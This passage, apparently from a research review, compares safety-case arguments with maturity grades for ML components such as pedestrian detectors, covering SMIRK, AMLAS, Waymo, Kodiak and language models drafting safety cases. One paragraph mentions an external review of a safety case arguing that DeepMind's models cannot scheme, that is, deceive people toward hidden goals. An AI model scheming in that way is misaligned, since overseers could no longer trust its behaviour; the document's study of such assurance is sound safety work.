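Readiness levels and Automotive SPICE can both take hazards into account. Teams that use readiness levels are supposed to choose their critical scenarios from a table of risks, and in Automotive SPICE the ML requirements come from the software requirements. If the vehicle's engineers have identified road workers as a group at risk, either method lets them pass this on to the people who collect and test the data. But the final rating does not show whether they did. Two suppliers could both have level 2 for ML testing even if only one has separate results for road workers. Aurora's readiness percentage hides the same kind of difference, although an assessor can look up which claims are unfinished.

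Like a high ML Test Score, these grades can still support part of a safety case. A good rating for ML testing supports the claim that the supplier kept its test data separate, and Booking.com's ownership check would support the claim that someone will respond when a model fails. *Maturity Framework* suggests that organisations with safety-critical applications choose stricter requirements than Booking.com's. Stricter requirements would help with neglected code and absent owners, but raising the required test coverage from 80% to 95% would not measure how often a carmaker's detector misses a road worker or set an acceptable miss rate.

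## Effort and expertise

A supplier that has to justify a pedestrian detector will want to know how many people the work takes, how long it takes and what skills they need. Authors usually name the participating organisations but rarely report working hours. For example, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang describe how they applied three stages of AMLAS to part of an open-source self-driving system, but not how long it took. In the table, "none found" marks a missing figure.

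| Application | Time | Organisations | People | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK safety case | Two-year project; working hours: none found | A research institute, a university and four firms | Ten authors; numbers by role: none found | 34 AMLAS artefacts, including 185 GB of images |
| Review of AMLAS with manufacturers A and B | Three one-hour workshops each; time spent on written answers: none found | NHS Digital, University of York, two manufacturers | Researchers and manufacturers' staff | Answers to a set of questions, no safety case |
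| Paige deployment safety case | None found | University of York, Paige, Oxford's university and hospital trust | Clinical, ML and safety specialists, a hospital IT manager | Eight hazards and an argument still without its evidence |
| Baidu Apollo safety case | None found | One university | Three authors, two of whom reviewed the result | 16 artefacts, 38 elements in the diagram |
| Aurora's safety cases | Unclear | One company | One person responsible for each claim | Up to thousands of pieces of evidence |
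| ML Test Score | Length of interviews: none found | Google | Interviewers and the maintainers of 36 systems | Scores on 28 tests |
| Booking.com's scorecard | Two-year rollout; working hours: none found | One company | System owners, people who judge the code | Monthly grades for hundreds of systems |

The two durations are calendar time, so they don't show how many people worked or for how many hours. They also cover different work, since the SMIRK team built a braking system, its training data and its safety case, while Booking.com graded systems that were already running. Dividing each two-year period by the number of systems would therefore make grading appear to take implausibly little effort.

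### SMIRK's two-year project

Borg and colleagues had a head start because some of the SMIRK partners had worked together since 2016, and several had worked on safety cages since 2018. The team had also replicated an earlier study of PeVi, the system they modelled SMIRK on. A company without this history should expect to need more than the two years. Public funders and industry split the cost equally.

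The project began with a prototype, followed by a hazard workshop with people from all six organisations. The team then developed the software and wrote substantial documentation alongside it. All group work took place online because of the pandemic.

The most formal activity was two inspections, of the requirements and of the data specification. The reviewers, all from automotive research and development, each received a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise and read the document alone. Two weeks after they started, everyone met and went through the entire document. The lead authors then corrected it, and the reviewers who had raised the issues checked the corrections.

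The team also used the separate lists of issues to estimate how much work remained, using capture-recapture. Suppose one reviewer finds ten faults and another finds eight, and four faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first reviewer's faults. If her eight are also 40% of all faults, there are about 20 in total. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. This only works if the reviewers search independently and the faults are about equally easy to find. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither reviewer has the expertise to recognise.

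SMIRK required some specialised expertise. Anyone can see whether a simulated pedestrian looks realistic, but Borg and colleagues point out that judging a simulated radar signature takes a sensor expert. The team also spent substantial time agreeing on what detection metrics meant, and they recommend internal training for other projects. A false positive rate can't be calculated without counting all the places in an image where the network correctly detected nobody, and there is no sensible way to do that. SMIRK's requirement therefore limits false positives per image.

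The workshop with the developers of AMLAS must have saved the team some confusion, but few companies can expect to have one. Building for a simulator saved much more work, because the team did not have to film pedestrians or pay people to label them, and could write the software in Python. They expect a version for a real car to need another programming language, because Python is not ideal for safety-critical software.

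### Storage and liability

The team wanted to publish everything, which created work that had little to do with safety. GitHub, where they put the code, strongly recommends keeping each project below 5 GB, and the data set was 37 times that size. The data set also needed access control, backups and someone to keep paying for storage after the project ended. No partner volunteered, but after long negotiations the non-profit AI Sweden agreed to host it.

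A manufacturer that keeps its data private doesn't have to find a public host, but it still has to store the data. If it retrains the detector, it also needs to keep the old version of the data, because an assessor may ask which images supported an earlier claim.

The industry partners were also very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability. Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can completely stall a research project. As a compromise, they added disclaimers and removed most of the record of what each partner had contributed. They accept that this weakens the study. It also means outsiders cannot work out which firm supplied which skills, or how much of the effort came from industry.

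Developers of real vehicles publish little of their safety cases, which is understandable if firms worry about being associated with even a simulated brake.

### Clinicians' time and engineers' patience

In the healthcare review, Laher and colleagues used six hours of workshops to ask manufacturers A and B whether each stage of AMLAS matched their existing practice, so the six hours don't measure the effort of applying AMLAS. The comparison alone took longer than the workshops, because staff had to consult colleagues elsewhere in the company before answering some questions.

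Both firms already produced much of the material that AMLAS needs for scoping, such as risk assessments and descriptions of the clinical workflow, for regulators or their own quality assurance. Manufacturer A was also preparing a safety case under DCB0129. Most of the additional effort would go into deriving requirements from hazards, which both firms had skipped, and setting safety requirements for the data.

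That step needs clinicians. The review group considered it best practice to involve them throughout, but recognised that their time is hard to get. It suggested involving them only at selected points or creating dedicated roles. A dedicated role is a large commitment for a small manufacturer, but a clinician who attends only occasional meetings may miss important decisions.

Manufacturer B told the reviewers it also worried that its engineers, who want to deploy models, might see safety as work that "takes them away from their core role". It proposed that the project owner map out the process and the engineers mark the stages that affect performance most, then log every change at those stages. This would save time, but a change that hardly affects average performance could still harm a small group of patients. Laher and colleagues suggest linking the logged changes to the safety requirements,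 which would help if those requirements cover such groups.

The participants also felt that software should complete most of the logs. This seems realistic for facts such as the date of a training run, the data version and the test results. Someone still has to write down why the team preferred one model to another.

Independent verification takes additional people as well as separate data. Manufacturer B called this "tricky" because extra data might be difficult to obtain.

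In the prostate study, Jia and colleagues divided the hazard analysis by expertise. People with clinical, ML and safety backgrounds examined the clinical workflow. The IT manager of a hospital's pathology department then helped trace technical causes, such as results that no longer matched the right patient. Jia and colleagues suggest that this division might use specialists' time more efficiently, because a pathologist needn't attend a discussion of file formats.

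The hospital also had to put the software through internal validation and then governance reviews by the department and the trust, and the department has to keep monitoring it after that. Connecting it to the hospital's other systems was one of the main difficulties, partly because the suppliers of those systems may not be available to help. A second site could reuse much of the clinical analysis but would have to repeat the technical part, because each site connected the software differently.

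### The people UL 4600 requires

The first edition of UL 4600 has 281 pages. Because the standard is so broad, the developer needs people who can speak for maintenance, operations and company culture, as well as its own technical experts and an independent assessor.

An in-house assessor is presumably cheaper than an outside firm and knows the product better, but may find it harder to tell colleagues that their evidence is inadequate. Either way, someone involved has to understand neural networks well enough to judge the evidence about them.

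Aurora found it difficult to make one person responsible for each claim, which suggests that coordination takes much of the effort. The person responsible for the claim that the car detects pedestrians at night, for example, might need test results from the perception team, camera specifications from the hardware team and route limits from operations. If any of these changes, the claim needs to be reviewed again. Edge Case's safety indicators and automatic change analysis could help, but a company has to pay for them before they save it any work.

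### Equal points for unequal work

With the ML Test Score, a conversation like those that Breck and colleagues had with Google's teams can be enough to find gaps. Closing them is the expensive part, and the cost varies enormously between tests that earn the same point:

- To check the code that specifies a model, engineers can feed it random data and train it for a single step. This is quick and catches many common mistakes.
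- To get the same model from the same data twice, they may have to control random numbers, the order in which parts of the model start, and the timing of parallel computations. Even then, it may not work.
- To learn how much an old model loses in quality, they can run a live experiment in which some users get outdated predictions.
- To check that better test results mean better results for users, they can give some users a deliberately worse model.

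A team in a hurry would do the quick tests first. For the last two, a carmaker would have to pay for simulations or closed-track tests.

The effort required also depends on what the employer already provides. One test is whether the team has tuned its training settings. Google has an internal tuning service that has substantially improved many systems. A team with access to it can earn the point with little work, while a small medical company may have to set up something similar first. Two equally skilled and diligent teams can therefore get different scores.

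Good tools don't make every task fast. Breck and colleagues report that highly efficient teams can take a new feature from idea to live use in as little as one to two months, even in a global system. At Booking.com, software fills in most of the scorecard, but owners still have to fix the problems it finds. Automotive SPICE takes more labour because qualified assessors do the grading.

### Language models that draft safety cases

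According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and creating and maintaining such a case by hand can take several months. Researchers have therefore tried to use language models for some of this work.

The Apollo study tests this directly. Odu and colleagues first wrote a safety case by hand for the component that predicts where other road users will go. They then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, write it five times under each of two conditions. The model received the AMLAS argument patterns, an explanation of GSN, a worked example and facts about Apollo in the first condition, and only a short request in the second. The scores measure similarity to the handwritten version, where 1 means identical.

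| Average of five runs | Full information | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU (shared sequences of words) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The information clearly helped, but much of it came from the manual work, in which the researchers had already analysed the hazards, derived the requirements and described the system. GPT-4o mostly had to put their results into the template, so it could have saved them that last step at most. The paper reports that the model made the work significantly faster, but the researchers timed neither the manual work nor the model.

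The handwritten version is also a poor standard for comparison. One of its requirements limits the average error in a predicted position to 0.001 metres, but no system can forecast where a pedestrian will walk to within a millimetre. A model that replaced this limit with a realistic one would have scored lower for similarity. Two of the authors reviewed the safety case on nine criteria, such as clarity and correct form, and gave it an average of 1.28, where 1 is the best mark. Apollo's developers have not reviewed it.

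The team had no access to driving or simulation data either, and assumed that the component showed no erroneous behaviour. They found that even this limited exercise required expertise in several areas, including safety standards and Apollo's architecture. They recommend adding an explicit review phase to AMLAS. The review would have to examine the numbers as well as the wording.

A newer study comes closer to a company's actual workload, although it concerns cybersecurity rather than safety. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) worked with Catalink, a small company whose wildfire monitor uses ML to find smoke and flames in camera images. The company must show that the product complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and the relevant information is scattered across design documents, test reports and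 internal records. An AI agent searched these documents and wrote 70 assurance cases for seven legal requirements.

Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 referred to a source. The other 49 may point to gaps in the company's documentation. A reference shows only which source the agent cited, not whether the document supports the claim, so Ikhwantri and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to check that. It was right 88% of the time on material from an independent auditor, but that test had at most 30 pairs of statements. The product owner examined 60 of the second model's judgements and rated the explanations 3.06 out of 5 on average.

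The researchers ran everything on local computers so that confidential documents never left them. Many manufacturers face the same constraint, which can rule out the most capable models. The researchers did not set out to measure working time, so their results don't show how many hours Catalink saved after counting the time needed to check the 70 cases.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, doubt that the savings would be large. The two NASA researchers reviewed 14 works, eight of which included some test of the models' effectiveness. In one, researchers asked a model for possible objections to 58 statements in a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the objections that people had written. But the published examples were small compared with a real safety case, and they were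 older than the models, which might have seen them in training. Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of the studies demonstrated that the approach works.

They argue that the hard part of a safety case is the thinking, which nobody can automate, and that a language model saves only some typing. As an invented example, if a safety case takes 1,000 hours, including 150 hours of writing, a model that did all the writing would save 150 hours. If engineers then needed 100 hours to check its text, the net saving would be 50 hours, or 5%.

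The claim about thinking is the weakest part of this argument because it dates from May 2025, and models have become much more capable since. If a model can find a hazard that the team overlooked, it may be worth using even if it saves no time. *SAFARI* (2026) tests this kind of ability by using real hazard analyses from industry to see how well several leading models describe hazardous events, rate the risks and propose safety goals. The paper describes earlier work on assistants for hazard analysis as mostly case studies or descriptions of particular systems.

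Graydon and Lehman's point about supervision is more convincing. Checking a fluent draft is a different task from writing one, and they want experiments on how well people check. A good experiment would give two groups of engineers the same component, let only one group use a model, and time both until an assessor accepted the result. It would also hide a few errors, such as a one-millimetre requirement, and count how many each group missed. Such studies are hard to find. Graydon and Lehman add that the comparison should include cheaper aids, since a checklist of common objections might help an engineer as much as a model trained on them.

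The effort itself may also be useful. Robin Bloomfield, a safety case specialist at City St George's, University of London, says in his talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025) that people may produce good safety cases either despite the struggle or because of it. In the first case, a model that removes the struggle is welcome. In the second, an engineer who has to explain why 93% accuracy is enough may discover that she can't, and she would miss this if a model wrote a plausible paragraph for her.

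## Whether practitioners found arguments or grades more usable

No study seems to have had the same practitioners write a safety case for an ML component, such as a pedestrian detector, and then grade that component against a rubric. Such a study could show whether the safety case is worth the effort, but for now any comparison has to draw on separate reports. These suggest that teams get started more quickly with grades and can use them to compare systems. Arguments are better for finding a wrong or missing requirement, but mainly when somebody deliberately looks for faults in them.

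### The EU's checklist applied to SMIRK

The closest case comes from the SMIRK project. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, which appeared the year before the AMLAS safety case, describes how eight people worked through a self-assessment list released in 2020 by experts appointed by the European Commission. The team answered fixed questions, as it would have with a maturity rubric, but the published assessment has no points or levels. The case therefore shows how people cope with ready-made questions, but not how they react to a grade.

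The team imagined a supplier, Company X, that sells SMIRK to a carmaker in four versions, from a minimal one trained only on simulated images to one that retrains itself in the car every night. Two students at Lund University drafted the answers. Two researchers from RISE refined them with the students and added an ethical perspective. Four people from the engineering firm Infotiv then checked the result from an industrial perspective.

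| Requirement | Main questions | Not applicable | What came up for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 11 | 3 | Drivers need to know when they can rely on the brake |
| Technical robustness and safety | 21 | 0 | Safety and security standards already cover much of this |
| Privacy and data governance | 6 | 0 | Real camera images show faces |
| Transparency | 5 | 2 | Logs must separate the safety cage's rejections from the network's errors |
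| Diversity and fairness | 10 | 4 | The company needs its own definition of fairness |
| Society and environment | 8 | 8 | Nothing |
| Accountability | 8 | 1 | Most questions repeat earlier ones |

The team judged 18 of the 69 main questions not applicable. Eight of these were about society and the environment, which they considered too broad for a supplier of one driver-assistance system. Most of the other ten assume that people interact with the AI directly, so they don't suit an emergency brake. One group, for example, concerns users who form an unhealthy relationship with the system.

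Other questions were more productive. One on over-reliance led the team to suggest a dashboard light that shows whether SMIRK is inside its ODD, although the carmaker would have to decide whether to include it. Another was how the company would detect unintended behaviour after the sale. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, a connected version could detect the error from the driver's braking. Needless braking produces no such signal, so the driver would need something like a feedback button. The two versions without a network connection couldn't report either kind of error.

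The team complained that the list's section on robustness was far too long and that most of the section on accountability repeated it or the section on transparency. They also objected that one question requires a definition of fairness without offering any to choose from, and that many questions read as if the product were already finished. They recommended separate lists for different stages of development, examples for each industry, and fewer repeated questions.

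Company X is fictional, so it could answer the questions easily. On paper, it trains all its staff in fairness, consults wheelchair users and children's representatives, and checks its data against a list of user groups from UL 4600. The version of SMIRK that the project later built had no children in its development data. The finished system resembles the minimal version, so this broke no promise, but it shows that a team can answer a question by describing what it plans to do.

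The answer on over-reliance depended on the safety cage to signal to the car whether conditions were suitable, but the finished safety cage cannot recognise fog. The answer was reasonable in 2021 and would have been wrong a year later. The list does not link answers to the design, so it would not alert anyone to the change.

### What people who write safety cases think of them

Researchers have asked practitioners about safety cases several times, though no survey from 2024 to 2026 seems to be specifically about safety cases for ML components. The most recent study is *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). Nine of its 19 interviewees had worked on assurance cases for cars, including self-driving ones. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) covers usability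 in the most detail. Diemert and colleagues summarise the other four studies in the table: Törner and Öhman (2008), Nair and colleagues (2012), Doss and Kelly (2016), and Almendra and colleagues (2022).

| Study | People | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törner and Öhman | 10 interviewed | Whether Swedish car companies should adopt safety cases | Good for communication, but extra work |
| Nair and colleagues | 52 surveyed | How companies manage safety evidence | Judging confidence is important and difficult |
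| Doss and Kelly | 31 surveyed | Safety work in fast, iterative projects | Teams need to re-evaluate the case regularly |
| Cheng and colleagues | 9 interviewed | Benefits, difficulties and good practice | Easy to read, hard to write |
| Almendra and colleagues | 31 surveyed | How requirements and assurance cases affect each other | Companies write them mainly because of rules |
| Diemert and colleagues | 19 interviewed | How people become confident that the claims are true | Review and deliberate doubt preferred to numbers |

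Cheng and colleagues interviewed each participant for 45 to 60 minutes about their experience, the benefits they saw and the problems they had met. Participants then rated the importance of each benefit and problem from 1 to 5. Better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety both averaged 3.86, while being easy to engage with averaged 3.14. These averages fit seven answers, not nine, so a one-point change in one person's rating would move the average by 0.14.

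The most important problem was navigating a large safety case, followed by keeping it up to date when the software changes, and then by needing special skills to write one. A safety assessor found the diagrams easy to understand, but participants thought constructing a convincing argument took considerable experience.

Diemert and colleagues found broad support for checking safety cases. Of the 19 practitioners, 17 had seen such checks benefit a project, although three also remembered projects where the checks had a negative effect. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers, customers or other stakeholders, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy a system.

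Thirteen practitioners disliked methods that calculate a numerical level of confidence. One wondered how to defend "86% confidence" to a regulator, and another pointed out that two experts might enter completely different numbers. The methods also take a lot of work. One needs at least three numbers for every claim, so an argument with 500 claims would need at least 1,500. But these objections are weak evidence that practitioners would dislike maturity rubrics. A confidence figure expresses how strongly somebody believes a claim, while a point in the ML Test Score records that a team ran a test, which is much easier to check.

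Both groups of interviewees probably view safety cases more favourably than the average engineer. Diemert and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks, and Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, of whom nine agreed. Engineers who tried one safety case and gave up are unlikely to appear in either study. The reports on rubrics have a similar bias, because Google and Booking.com staff wrote about schemes their own companies had designed.

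The products differ too. Most experience with rubrics comes from online services, where a team can usually undo a bad release within minutes, while most experience with arguments comes from products that can kill people. If a team that ranks hotels finds its rubric convenient, part of the reason may be that hotel rankings are easier to assess than pedestrian detection.

### Getting started

Grades were clearly easier to use than arguments. Google's interviewers found gaps just by going through the ML Test Score with teams, and two students could draft answers to the European list. A safety case, however, starts with deriving requirements from hazards, which manufacturers A and B had never done.

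Defenders of arguments can reply that a quick start is of little use if it begins in the wrong place. A team that starts from accuracy can score points for months before anyone asks how accurate the detector has to be. An argument also needn't begin with a complicated diagram. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language, without graphical notation, partly to make it more usable inside the company. Each row contains a piece of the argument, a link to the evidence, limitations, and alternatives that the company rejected. One of the practitioners in the 2024 interviews complained that the standard notations add unnecessary detail.

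However, Waymo had years of test methods and road data to put into its tables. A small supplier could easily copy the format but would have much less to put in it.

### Who can answer the questions

Developers can answer most of the ML Test Score themselves, but a safety case also requires people who understand the hazards and the rest of the system. Data scientists get little help with their part of the safety case. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) describes a tool that guides teams through the AMLAS patterns, but reports no known tool that helps data scientists produce the evidence in the software they use every day.

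A question that one person can answer quickly may not be a good one to ask them. Google's speech team was sure that its system could not be biased until interviewers asked about dialects. The European list has the opposite problem because it covers decisions that Company X could not make alone, such as how to warn a driver or prevent over-reliance.

Arguments seem to work better than grades when several professions have to agree. Seven of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed valued the clear structure of arguments for communicating within the team and with assessors. An assessor at a US federal agency explained that this structure lets regulators say more precisely what is wrong, so manufacturers understand more easily what they have to fix. A manufacturer would learn from a low monitoring score which area to work on, but not which step in its reasoning the regulator doubts.

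### Comparing teams

Grades make comparison easy, as in Booking.com's monthly reports. Nobody has reported comparing safety cases in a similar way, and the practitioners' distrust of confidence figures suggests that calculating a number for each case would not make them easy to compare.

Comparing ML components also has dangers, however. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) summarises an April 2024 seminar of researchers and industrial engineers. They called a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. The same detector could be safe enough for a delivery robot moving at walking pace but far too unreliable for a car. The participants wanted companies to attach metrics to requirements instead of components.

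This suggests that comparing suppliers on a specific measurement would be fairer than comparing their total scores. A carmaker could ask two suppliers what share of children their detectors miss at 40 metres, and require both to count misses in the same way. It could then compare the answers even if the suppliers' safety cases had completely different structures. For a company with hundreds of models and no serious hazards, a scorecard is still much cheaper.

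### Finding what is missing

The best evidence for arguments on this test also shows how they fail. One practitioner told Diemert and colleagues that his or her organisation had written a safety case for each release of a product. When staff first looked systematically for reasons to doubt the argument, they found about 25 problems that writing several safety cases had not revealed, and around 12 of these were hard to fix.

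Such doubts are called defeaters. For a pedestrian detector, a defeater might be "the training data contain nobody in work clothes", and the team would have to find evidence against it or change the product. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters. Their main complaint was that they never knew when to stop, since an engineer can always think of another doubt. Some also worried that a long list of doubts in a finished safety case would alarm outsiders, even if the team had dealt with all of them.

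Fresh reviewers also help. At Waymo, specialists who did not develop the test methods write the safety case. The owners of the methods then check it, and another reviewer looks for bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers a different kind of system. In that safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its models are unable to scheme, meaning to deceive people in pursuit of hidden goals. The outside reviewers found no analysis of how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed. They recommend that reviewers identify the weakest parts themselves before reading the developer's opinion.

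The best argument for lists is that they also catch omissions, and people who write safety cases already use them for this. Nine of the 19 practitioners checked their cases against lists, some of them drawn from UL 4600. Some participants in the 2018 study thought safety cases were too flexible because a manufacturer can leave out an awkward subject. A fixed list makes that harder. For example, the European list includes fairness, which AMLAS does not explicitly check.

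A list contains only what its writers thought of, but a sceptic can challenge any claim in an argument. Arguments therefore do better on this test, as long as somebody is willing to be the sceptic.

### Keeping up with retraining

Software can recalculate much of a model's grade the same day a developer retrains it, but updating a safety case takes longer. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated managing change as their second most important problem and blamed poor tools and the separation of safety cases from everyday development. Participants in the 2024 seminar also wanted to replace manual evaluation, which is too slow for the quick releases of autonomous systems, but they disagreed on how. Some researchers treat the argument as a model from which a computer can calculate results, while others see it mainly as a way for people to communicate.

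A detector can change without its grade changing, however, because the ML Test Score gives points for running tests, whatever the results. If a safety case linked its claims to results, readers could at least see which claims rest on tests of the old version. Interviewees in both studies recommended treating the case as a living document, but neither study measured how often teams update one. Grades take less work to keep current. Arguments may be more informative after retraining, but only if teams maintain them, and nobody has documented that maintenance for an ML component.

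### Waymo's grades inside an argument

Waymo scores each new version of its driving software and uses an argument to justify the scoring. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 criteria that the company reviews before it approves a version. For one of them, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. Each scenario counts for or against the software depending on whether the software does better or worse than the model driver. Waymo grades the scenarios in groups, such as conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists, and each group has its own passing score.

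Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the safety case has to justify each criterion, including its target, and show credible evidence that the software meets it. To judge the evidence, Waymo considers how mature its processes are and how consistently staff follow them. A good grade from a maturity rubric could help show that the evidence is credible, but it could not justify a target such as SMIRK's borrowed 93%.

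This division of labour also deals with part of the retraining problem. The argument is mostly about the methods, so it can stay largely the same while each new version gets new scores. The risk is that a weakness in a method affects every version. In an invented example, the software avoids ten collisions the model driver would have had but causes six the model driver would have avoided, so the group's score is a net four collisions avoided. If all six collisions it causes involve children, the score doesn't show this serious problem, and scoring the next retrained version the same way won't show it either.

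Waymo has some protection against this. It separately reviews notable events from all the criteria that involve pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and it looks at scenarios with a high potential for injury. It does not add the 12 results together. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total for such different risks is not currently achievable, so experts have to weigh them. This expert review is harder to automate than the ML Test Score, but it lets a reviewer reject a version because of alarming results in one group.

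All the authors work for Waymo and do not publish the passing scores, so outsiders can see how the method works but not how strict it is. Waymo (2025) says the industry still has no consensus on how to decide whether a vehicle is ready.

### Kodiak's percentage

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, calculates an Autonomy Readiness Measure, the percentage of claims and evidence in its safety case that it considers materially complete. The measure is much like Aurora's readiness percentage, and Kodiak calculates it separately for each use. According to Kodiak AI, the figure in November 2025 was 100% for industrial sites and 78% for long-haul routes.

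The long-haul figure has since risen quickly. Heavy Duty Trucking reports 84% for February 2026 and 93% for the end of August, and Kodiak AI (2026) also gave investors the 93% figure. A Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), puts it at 99% by the end of October. Kodiak says it will not start driverless motorway service until the safety case is complete, and plans to start by the end of the year.

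The separate figures are a good idea because they show that evidence from an industrial site does not establish whether a truck is safe on a motorway. Customers and investors can also follow the company's progress without reading the safety case. But the figure rose by nine points in the six months to August and then by six in only two months. The rise may have sped up because many claims were nearly finished in August, or because Kodiak became less strict about what counts as materially complete, and the percentage doesn't show which.

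A launch date adds to this uncertainty. If the trucks cannot start until the measure reaches 100%, managers have a reason to call the last few claims complete. An independent assessor could check those claims, and Kodiak could publish which claims were still open at 99% to help outsiders judge the remaining risk.
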